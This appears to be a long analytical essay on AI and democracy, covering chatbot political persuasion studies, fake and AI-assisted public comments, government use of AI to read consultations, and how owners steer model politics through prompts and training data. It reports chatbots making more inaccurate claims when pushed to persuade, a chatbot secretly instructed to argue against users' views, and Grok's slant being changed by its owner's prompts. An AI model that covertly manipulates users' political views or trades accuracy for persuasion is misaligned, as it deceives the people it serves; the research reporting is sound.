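*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 ordinary political issues, such as public sector pay. In the average condition, the model moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

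The most successful instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

But models that made more claims also made less accurate ones. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims in a conversation. Thirty percent of those claims, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average persuasive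 conversation.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of pushing a model to say as much as possible. If so, a company should be able to make a model more truthful without making it much less convincing when it argues for something true.

Costello and Pelrine's team told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when it argued for them, about two-thirds less than without that instruction, and still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against them. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. So truth can have a large advantage, but much of it comes from the company's training and instructions, which an owner who wanted different results could change.

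Many political choices have no correct answer for a chatbot to converge on. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots talked to voters about the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted preferences clearly more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. AI may also be better at persuasion than any campaign's staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared it with elite debaters, including four world champions.

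### How often it happens

These results have alarmed people who imagine chatbots swinging elections. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study the media, have argued that such fears are exaggerated because mass persuasion is hard and a message has to reach people before it can work. Simon gave a September 2026 essay the title *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet.*

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this argument in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot,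 and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated that in a referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

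The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. Although the researchers had added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

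This is good news about secret manipulation, but it also limits the hopes for chatbots, because an honest assistant can't correct a false belief that never comes up. The comparison isn't exact, since people who ask a question want an answer, whereas these participants got an opinion they had not asked for. The chatbot's slant does matter once people are talking about a subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to be positive about social media shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD more than a balanced one, and 0.101 SD of that remained three weeks later.

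Much therefore depends on how many people raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues of any kind. At the 5.75 percent rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss politics or social issues about once a fortnight, though a few keen users probably account for many of these conversations. A study cited in Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* found that 13 percent of eligible voters used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote during the 2024 UK general election.

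These numbers are too large to dismiss, but the people who would benefit most may be the least likely to use such chatbots. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) says that committed partisans probably wouldn't choose to talk to the kind of chatbot it tested. And Wang and colleagues found a shift away from agreement on Reddit after ChatGPT's release.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

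Even if chatbots do bring people together, people may end up agreeing on something false. There is an exact relationship between how wrong individuals are and how much they disagree:

average squared error = (average belief − truth)² + (spread of beliefs)²

The spread is the standard deviation of people's beliefs. Suppose immigrants make up 20 percent of a country's population, but half the citizens think the figure is 10 percent and half think it is 30. Everyone is wrong by 10 points, but the average belief is exactly right, so the equation is 100 = 0² + 10². If everyone then asks a chatbot, which tells them 26 percent, and they all believe it, everyone is wrong by only 6 points and the equation becomes 36 = 6² + 0².

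Each citizen is now better informed, and they no longer disagree. But their errors used to cancel out when their opinions were combined, as in a vote, and now those errors all lie in the same direction. Nobody has a neighbour whose lower figure might make them doubt the chatbot.

Asking a second chatbot helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two chatbots are each wrong on 20 percent of claims and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 percent. If they learned the same errors from the same text, both could be wrong on as many as 20 percent. Perplexity's agreement with Grok is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, since both may have relied on the same mistaken report. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found chatbots repeating misinformation on subjects from wars to royal quarrels. Shared errors matter most for claims that experts have got wrong,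 because the text that models learn from will repeat the error many times.

### A year of ordinary use

The best-supported part of Matthews and Williams's argument is that people change their minds when a chatbot gives them relevant facts. It is also fairly well established that the models agree on clear-cut claims, but their accuracy depends on the subject and on what their makers tell them to do. The weakest part is the assumption that enough people will ask chatbots about politics to change public opinion.

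Researchers could test that assumption on Velez and colleagues' platform with different instructions. They could give one group an ordinary assistant for a year, a second an assistant that puts accuracy first, and a third a good search engine. They would need to let people talk about whatever they liked and pay them the same whether or not they mentioned politics. If the effects were as small as that of the hidden campaign, each comparison would need at least twice as many people as the 2,566 who completed the final survey.

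Every few months, the researchers would ask factual questions about politics and measure how accurate the answers were and how far apart Republicans and Democrats were. Some questions should be about unsettled matters, such as what a new tariff would do to prices, so that the researchers could later score the answers against what happened rather than against expert opinion at the time. Matthews and Williams would have a strong case if the people with assistants grew closer together and also did better on those questions than the people with search engines. If they grew closer together but did worse, they would have been adopting one another's mistakes.

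## Who was heard when public debate moved online?

The web's enthusiasts expected it to give citizens better information, an audience and some influence over government. More people did take part in politics, but taking part doesn't guarantee that anyone will read what they post or that officials will act on what they submit. Elite capture can happen at either stage, because a few people may get most of the attention, or organised interests may take over the channels governments use to consult the public.

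### Who spoke, and who had an audience

Connecting everyone to the network, as Gore proposed, would not have given them an equal voice. Karpf cites the communication scholar Eszter Hargittai, who found that differences in digital skill worsened political inequality between social classes even once everyone could get broadband. He also cites three political scientists, Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady, who in 2012 called the internet largely a "weapon of the strong". They thought it increased the advantage that wealthy, white and well-educated people already had in American politics.

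A small minority also writes most of the political posts. The Pew Research Center found that 10 percent of American adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 97 percent of the group's tweets about national politics in the year to June 2019. In the 2024 experiment on Bluesky, engagement with toxic posts was similarly concentrated.

Even the people who post a lot may have few readers. In *The Myth of Digital Democracy*, Matthew Hindman reported that both links and traffic to political websites follow a power law. He and two computer scientists had earlier surveyed almost three million web pages on subjects such as abortion, gun control and the presidency. On each subject, a few sites received most of the links. Under a power law, the audience of the site ranked r is:

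audience = C / rᵃ

C is the audience of the top site, and a sets how steeply audiences fall with rank. If 1,000 political sites share a million visits a day and a is 1, the top site gets about 134,000 visits, the tenth gets 13,400 and the last gets 134. The top ten together get 39 percent of the visits, and the bottom 500 get 9 percent.

Now suppose 9,000 more people start sites, so that there are ten times as many speakers, as Benkler hoped, but the public still makes a million visits a day. If the same law holds, the newcomers average 26 visits a day each, and the original thousand sites keep more than three-quarters of the traffic.

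Hindman thought search engines helped produce this pattern. They ranked heavily linked sites near the top, where more people found them and linked to them in turn. He also found that the most popular political bloggers were at least as select a group as newspaper columnists, judging by their education.

A power law describes how unequal audiences are, but not who has the largest ones or how long they keep them. Nick Davis, for example, had no audience on the Monday he began his boycott of Sinclair. Feeds that recommend posts by strangers have since made sudden success like his more common, and Williams is right that some of the people who benefited held views that editors used to exclude. The group of people with large audiences stayed small, but the web let new people into it.

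### Petitions and public comments

A petition that an official has to answer can get someone heard without a large readership, but most petitions never get that far. Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri followed more than 8,000 petitions on the British prime minister's website and reported in 2013 that 94 percent fell short of the 500 signatures needed for an official response. The number of signatures on the first day strongly predicted the final total, which favours anyone who starts with a mailing list. Most petitions failed because too few people saw them or cared, not because anyone manipulated or ignored them.

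When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to publish the draft, invite comments from anyone, and consider the comments it receives. Most agencies collect them through Regulations.gov. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published there. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025.

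The number of comments grew because a few proposals attracted huge organised responses, and this happened more often over time. Agencies were not proposing more rules. The site held 19.77 million comments on 62,432 sets of proposals, an average of 317 each, but the comments were so unevenly distributed that the average is misleading. The distribution roughly follows a power law, as it did for the links Hindman studied, though another skewed curve fits about as well.

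Marcum and Paine both read public comments when they were federal officials. They say that when a rule draws a very large number of comments, few contain information that could improve it. The law favors those few, because it requires agencies to consider arguments but not to count how many people made them. Campaigners still want large numbers of comments, because journalists report the totals and politicians notice them.

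The best-known attempt to inflate public participation with fake comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments through its own system. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

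Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms, which took names and addresses they already held and falsely said that these people had agreed to join. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. According to internal documents, the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, but three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

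Slightly more fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it. A 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million of the supporting comments, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million.

Many people took part in the FCC's consultation, since about four million comments seem to have been genuine. There were more than four fake comments for every genuine one, which made the total useless as a measure of public opinion. But the fakes probably didn't decide the outcome. The FCC had proposed the repeal before anyone commented, and it could lawfully have gone ahead even if every comment had been genuine and opposed to it.

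Official totals stayed easy to distort for years afterwards. Commenters who attached a file on Regulations.gov were asked how many people it represented, and the site added their answer, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants when the real number was just over 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

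### Taiwan and Madrid

Taiwan's government asked citizens to help draft new rules. In 2014 protesters occupied government buildings for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. The government then invited g0v, a community of volunteer programmers who had supported the protest, to build a platform for discussing new laws. The platform, vTaiwan, opened in 2015. Participants voted on one another's statements using Polis, software that shows which statements win support across opposing groups. Officials, experts and companies then met to work out recommendations.

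MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues by August 2018 and that, according to vTaiwan's website, 80 percent of them had led to "decisive government action". In its most famous case, supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on seven statements about matters such as registering private passenger vehicles. After talks with Uber and taxi drivers, the government adopted new regulations along those lines.

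The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because, according to Participedia, an issue usually needed a government body to sponsor or approve it before it could go ahead. So these were mostly questions on which officials already wanted help.

A proposal could also fail after it became a bill. The finance ministry had spent about four years trying to settle how shops could sell alcohol online. In March 2016 about 450 people discussed it on vTaiwan, and within weeks they had a solution. A limited number of sellers would accept only credit cards, and buyers would collect their orders from convenience stores, which would keep alcohol away from children. The government sent a bill to parliament by late April. A new president took office that year, and her administration withdrew every pending bill, including this one, which never became law.

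Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". In a later interview, quoted in Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, he said that no major decision had gone through it since 2018 and that legislators didn't take it seriously because the government didn't have to adopt its recommendations. A draft of *Plurality*, a book on Taiwan's digital democracy, added that each discussion took a lot of effort and that the range of subjects was narrow. A volunteer found the passage in 2024 and asked others in a chat archived by g0v (2024) whether they should help to correct it.

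The narrow range was partly the government's choice. It used vTaiwan only for the digital economy because it expected people who cared about such matters to be comfortable online. One of g0v's founders thought the platform would have gained more credibility by covering pensions and labour law, which affect far more people. Volunteers still run vTaiwan to try out new methods, but People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* notes that it no longer has direct government support.

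It is also unclear how many people took part. MIT Technology Review reported that 200,000 people had joined a discussion, while Democracy Technologies gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020. If all 26 discussions had been as large as the one on alcohol, fewer than 12,000 people would have contributed, even counting people once for each discussion they joined. vTaiwan declined mainly because politicians could ignore it, and a low turnout would have made it easier to ignore.

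Taiwan's official petition site, Join, had a much larger public, with nearly five million of the country's 23 million people using it by 2018. Once a petition has 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects each proposal. People used Join to debate a new hospital, fishing in a marine park and whether to cane drunk drivers. The duty to reply may have attracted them, but Join's popularity can't be attributed to that alone, because civil servants also ran the site from inside the government and it covered subjects that more people cared about.

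Almost half a million people signed up to Madrid's online platform, Decide Madrid, and from 2015 they submitted 28,000 proposals for new policies. Noveck reports that only one became policy, and that sign-ups then fell sharply. This count excludes the projects that residents chose through the city's participatory budget.

Madrid's platform failed largely because its members' support was spread too thinly across proposals. The city promised a public vote on any proposal supported by 1 percent of residents over 16, or about 27,000 people. But the platform had 28,000 proposals and half a million members, or only about 18 members for each proposal. Even if every member had supported ten, the average proposal would have had around 180 supporters. Most proposals could never get enough attention to reach 27,000, so officials seldom had to decide whether to ignore one.

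### Cheaper letters

AI makes it easier for anyone to write a good submission. A tenant who has never read a regulation can ask a chatbot to explain a proposal, find the clause that affects her and turn her complaint into an argument that officials have to consider. A small charity without a policy department can do the same. Nyhan and colleagues thought this could be one of the most important changes.

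Companies and lobbyists get the same help, and they also have staff who notice when an agency publishes a proposal, and lists of people to contact about it. The tenant has to hear about the consultation before AI can help her respond, so making writing easier removes only one of her disadvantages.

It also makes letters less informative. Karpf pointed out that people who went to a town meeting or wrote to a newspaper had at least cared enough to make the effort. Officials could treat a long, individual letter as a sign of strong feeling, and they could recognise form letters and set them aside. AI can word every letter in a campaign differently. Soon after the attorney general's findings, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2021), said that investigators had caught the net neutrality fakes because they were crude, and warned that AI would produce more convincing ones.

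The clearest case so far comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the regional air pollution authority voted on rules imposing fees that started at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The authority's staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item, but this time it received more than 20,000 e-mails opposing the plan, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

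The authority's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had written, and three knew nothing about the messages sent in their names. The Los Angeles Times obtained the records, and Government Technology ran the newspaper's story in 2026 as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

That headline overstates the evidence. CiviClick offers AI help with writing but did not answer the newspaper's questions, so nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI. Planning Magazine says more carefully that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the e-mails. Three out of five is also a tiny sample. Even if the people who replied were typical, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. CiviClick's chief executive said his company had contacted more than half a million people from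 its database. A 4 percent response would produce 20,000 real messages, so most of the e-mails could be genuine.

Agency insiders thought the e-mails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, and it is impossible to tell which pressure mattered most. The consultant did not say who paid for the campaign. If a gas company or trade association paid for it, board members had no way of knowing that when they voted.

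Fake or inflated support is most dangerous when officials are trying to learn what the public thinks. In the net neutrality case, the FCC had already chosen its policy and could use the comments to justify it. The California board, however, was closely divided, and its members may have taken the e-mails as a sign of what voters thought.

### Officials who read with AI

Governments are also using AI to read what people send them. In Britain, a government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. This cost £240, about half a penny per response, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government hopes such tools will eventually save 75,000 days of work a year. Demand for Consult already exceeds supply, so departments have to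 join a waiting list until a wider release planned for 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). The Department for Transport (2025) has built a similar tool.

Consult seems to sort responses about as well as people do. The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it had two chances to find a match and each group had one. A fairer test uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses a theme or assigns a wrong one. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

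Agreement on themes does not mean that anyone has considered a person's argument. Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's work, about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. The review team did read the responses of "stakeholders" in detail. Officials usually use that word for organisations with an interest in the subject. If that is what it meant here, people read what water companies and campaign groups wrote, but most responses from the public were read only by software. Without the tool, the public's responses might have received even less attention, but the difference in treatment is still a mild form of the inequality that the web was supposed to reduce.

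Sorting comments can also lose minority views, as LLM summaries often do. Weinberg (2026) suggests in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that people be shown how the software classified their comments so that they can object, which would take little extra work because the software already has that information.

More worryingly, American agencies have started to use AI to gauge opinion in public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The count of supporters and opponents is what a fake campaign can change most easily. If 700 of 1,000 commenters support a rule and a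 lobbyist adds 5,000 letters against it, each worded differently, support falls from 70 percent to about 12.

A tool that listed the distinct arguments would be much harder to manipulate. The 5,000 letters might contain only three or four arguments, and the software could group the rewordings of each. Such a list would also suit American law, under which arguments matter rather than totals. Used this way, AI could undo some of the harm that AI-written letters cause. The list would not help elected politicians who want to know how many voters care, because they would need to know which letters came from real people.

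### Who has to answer?

None of these tools requires a government to respond. Consult sorts the public's responses, and ministers can do what they like with the results. When officials have to answer, it is because of a law or rule, such as Join's threshold of 5,000 signatures, and they would have the same duty if they read everything on paper.

In the United States, agencies must consider and respond to public comments, and a court can overturn a rule if an agency fails to explain its reasoning. This duty is stronger than anything vTaiwan had, though an agency can satisfy it by explaining why it disagrees. AI might weaken the duty. ProPublica reported that an official at the Department of Transportation told colleagues it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft rule from Google's Gemini. The advocacy group Public Citizen describes a planned government tool called SweetREX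 that could pick out regulations to abolish, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with human oversight left to the agency's discretion.

A lobbyist's software could then write the comments and an agency's software could write the reply, without any official weighing the arguments. Tech Policy Press says there are reasonable arguments that an agency would break the law if it only approved a model's text, but no court has tested them. Former officials told Lee that rules made with AI might not survive a legal challenge, because agencies have to show their reasoning and most AI systems can't reliably explain theirs.

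Weinberg sees more hope in using AI after a consultation ends. Software could track each recommendation through later decisions and publish a record of which ones officials adopted, changed or dropped. Officials would then find it more embarrassing to ignore people, and an opposition party or a journalist could use the record. Such a record would have shown the 450 people who worked on Taiwan's alcohol rules where their proposal stopped, but the new government could still have withdrawn the bill.

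## Who controls what platforms and AI models say?

The firms that faked comments to the FCC had to use a system that somebody else ran, whereas the owner of a platform or an AI model can change the system itself. Hanania sees more limits on that power than Komaitis, who sees almost none.

### From many sites to a few owners

On the early web, nobody could limit the reach of one side of an argument, because the argument took place on thousands of separate sites. That changed once readers gathered on a few platforms and publishers came to depend on them. In *Civic Information Architecture*, Zuckerman (2026) calls an owner's control over what people see or share "platform power". Meta used this power in Canada in 2023, when a new law required platforms to share revenue with news publishers. It blocked news on its platforms there instead, and traffic to Canadian news sites fell steeply.

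Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon dismissed most of its executives and about half its staff. The company stopped moderating false information that could harm people caught up in crises. It also dropped its policy against misleading claims about election results and let Donald Trump and other banned users return.

It is harder to show how much Musk changed what people read. The best measurement comes from a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which X's ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20 percent more often than its chronological feed did. But Musk already owned X by then, and without the same figures from before the sale, nobody can say how much of that difference he introduced. Many left-leaning users also left after he took over, so the conversation on X could have moved right even if the software had stayed the same.

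Governments can also influence who owns a platform. A 2024 US law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. In January 2026 ByteDance approved a sale to a group that includes Oracle, whose controlling owner, Larry Ellison, is reportedly close to Trump. Watchdogs are still investigating whether TikTok's recommendations have shifted to the right.

### Four places to change an answer

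A platform's owner mostly decides how far other people's words travel, but an AI company's product writes the words. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, lists several ways in which companies influence a model's politics. Together with the model's choice of search results, they give a company four places to intervene:

| What the company changes | Effect on a political answer | What outsiders can see |
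|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns more from some sources than from others | Little, since companies describe their data vaguely |
| Preference training | Raters or rules reward some answers over others | Only the finished model's behaviour |
| System prompt (standing instructions added to each conversation) | The model adopts a tone or distrusts certain sources | Everything, if the company publishes the whole prompt |
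| Search sources | The model reads some pages and not others before it answers | The pages it cites, but not why it chose them |

Preference training is probably the best place to hide a slant. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites research in which a small number of slanted training examples shifted a model's positions, even on topics the examples didn't cover.

Web search can slant an AI model's answers without anyone at the company intending it. Miyazaki and Hall collected 36,300 answers from five models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI, Musk's AI company, on which party fictional Japanese voters should support. The models leaned towards the Japanese Communist Party, and Stanford APARC reports that the party's website and newspaper were among their most-cited sources. Japan's main news outlets block AI companies' software from reading their pages, but the party's newspaper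 is free and open to all.

### What xAI changed in Grok

xAI says that its chatbot, Grok, is politically neutral. *The New York Times* checked this by giving Grok the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates in 2025 and asking it 41 political questions each time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results.

With the prompt from mid-May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the prompt told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers and, according to Fortune (2025), to assume that some information from the media was biased. Grok now said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

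By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the newspaper, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, that version was much more neutral and gave answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the best evidence that the slant came from the prompt and not from anything the model had learned in training.

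Musk's influence was sometimes more direct. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". Its answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his main concerns, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reported. Musk could also affect some answers just by posting. The programmer Simon Willison found that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

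Other changes to Grok's prompt embarrassed xAI. In May 2025 an employee acting alone added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it. After the "MechaHitler" episode in July, xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, but brought it back within days.

Grok still differed from its rivals in 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models three times whom to vote for in each of 479 US midterm races, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), Grok 4.7 chose a Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate (92 percent), while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97 percent). Each model also refused more than 300 times. Neither model's choices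 followed local opinion closely. GPT, for example, chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

GPT's slant seems to be built into the model, while Grok's seems to depend on the pages it finds through web search. When Convovo turned off search for 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, but Grok refused 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that with search on, Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and X in 41 percent. It is unclear whether xAI steered Grok to those pages, because each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could not see.

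Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect how people experience ChatGPT. But Parikh said he got similar recommendations from the apps with simple changes to the prompt.

Musk also owns an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which xAI's model writes. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. They used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence, how likely its author was to support conservatives or liberals, and scored each biography by the difference. Politicians' voting records in Congress gave them a separate measure of ideology, on which higher numbers are more conservative. On average, Grokipedia's score differed from Wikipedia's by:

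0.067 + (0.227 × ideology)

For a Democrat at −0.3, the two terms cancel out. For a Republican at 0.5, the biography moves 0.18 to the right, and for the most liberal Democrats it moves left. So Grokipedia exaggerates the differences between politicians and also leans right overall. It did not favour the Republicans whom Musk's political action committee had helped. Their biographies moved by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without his money, and chance could easily explain the gap. The classifier can't always distinguish describing a politician's views from endorsing them, so some of the apparent exaggeration may just be fuller description.

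### Washington's rule on neutral AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order applies only to LLMs that federal agencies buy, and requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

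That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), turned the order into contract terms. Sellers must provide basic documentation and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt. The memo uses the word "woke" only in the title of the order, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) described its terms as similar to the rules for any high-risk contract.

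In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises how the government has applied the order. Sellers largely evaluate their own models, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". A coalition that included Hickok's organisation complained that Grok broke the order, citing its statements about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but the case shows how officials could enforce a neutrality rule against some companies but not others.

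The order doesn't seem to have pushed the main public models to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably with politics in Washington. Schaul tested chatbots for *The Washington Post* in June 2026 with more than two dozen political questions, and the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. But companies may supply agencies with different versions, which the public can't test. Republicans still complain of liberal bias in AI. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) describes a December 2026 speech in which Vice President JD Vance criticised AI developers' politics, and accuses him of overlooking Musk.

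### Chinese state media in everyone's models

China regulates political answers much more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Solomon Messing, a political scientist, compared how favourably nine current models described China and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable in both Chinese and English. Even in English it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". We can't tell from this test whether DeepSeek trained the model to comply with the rules or the model learned the phrases from Chinese text.

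The second explanation matters because it could also apply to American models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a public collection of web text that developers use for training with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than three million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

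The researchers then gave Llama 2, a model from Meta, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave more favourable answers about China than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web pages had a smaller effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

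Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, but showed no such preference on questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, models also tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language if the country's press was less free.

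People in those countries may write more kindly about their governments. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment, which probably made it easier to change. The researchers admit that no single study is conclusive, but the Llama experiment shows that the mechanism works. Messing repeated the country comparison using newer models and found the same pattern.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* warned about AI that governments control, and Waight's findings extend the warning to AI that governments don't control. Outright falsehoods may be less of a problem. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories. But a model can reject a fabricated story about a war and still describe a government in that government's preferred terms.

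### Why Grok still contradicts Musk

Matthews argues that even a model trained by Musk does not reflect Musk's politics. Schaul's test supports him. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. However, the test used the developers' interface with its own brief instructions, so it may have missed any slant that companies add to the public versions of their models.

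These failures suggest that it is hard to give a model a whole new ideology. A general instruction to be politically incorrect changes a model's answers on many subjects at once, and some shift in the opposite direction from the one intended, as Grok's did on abortion.

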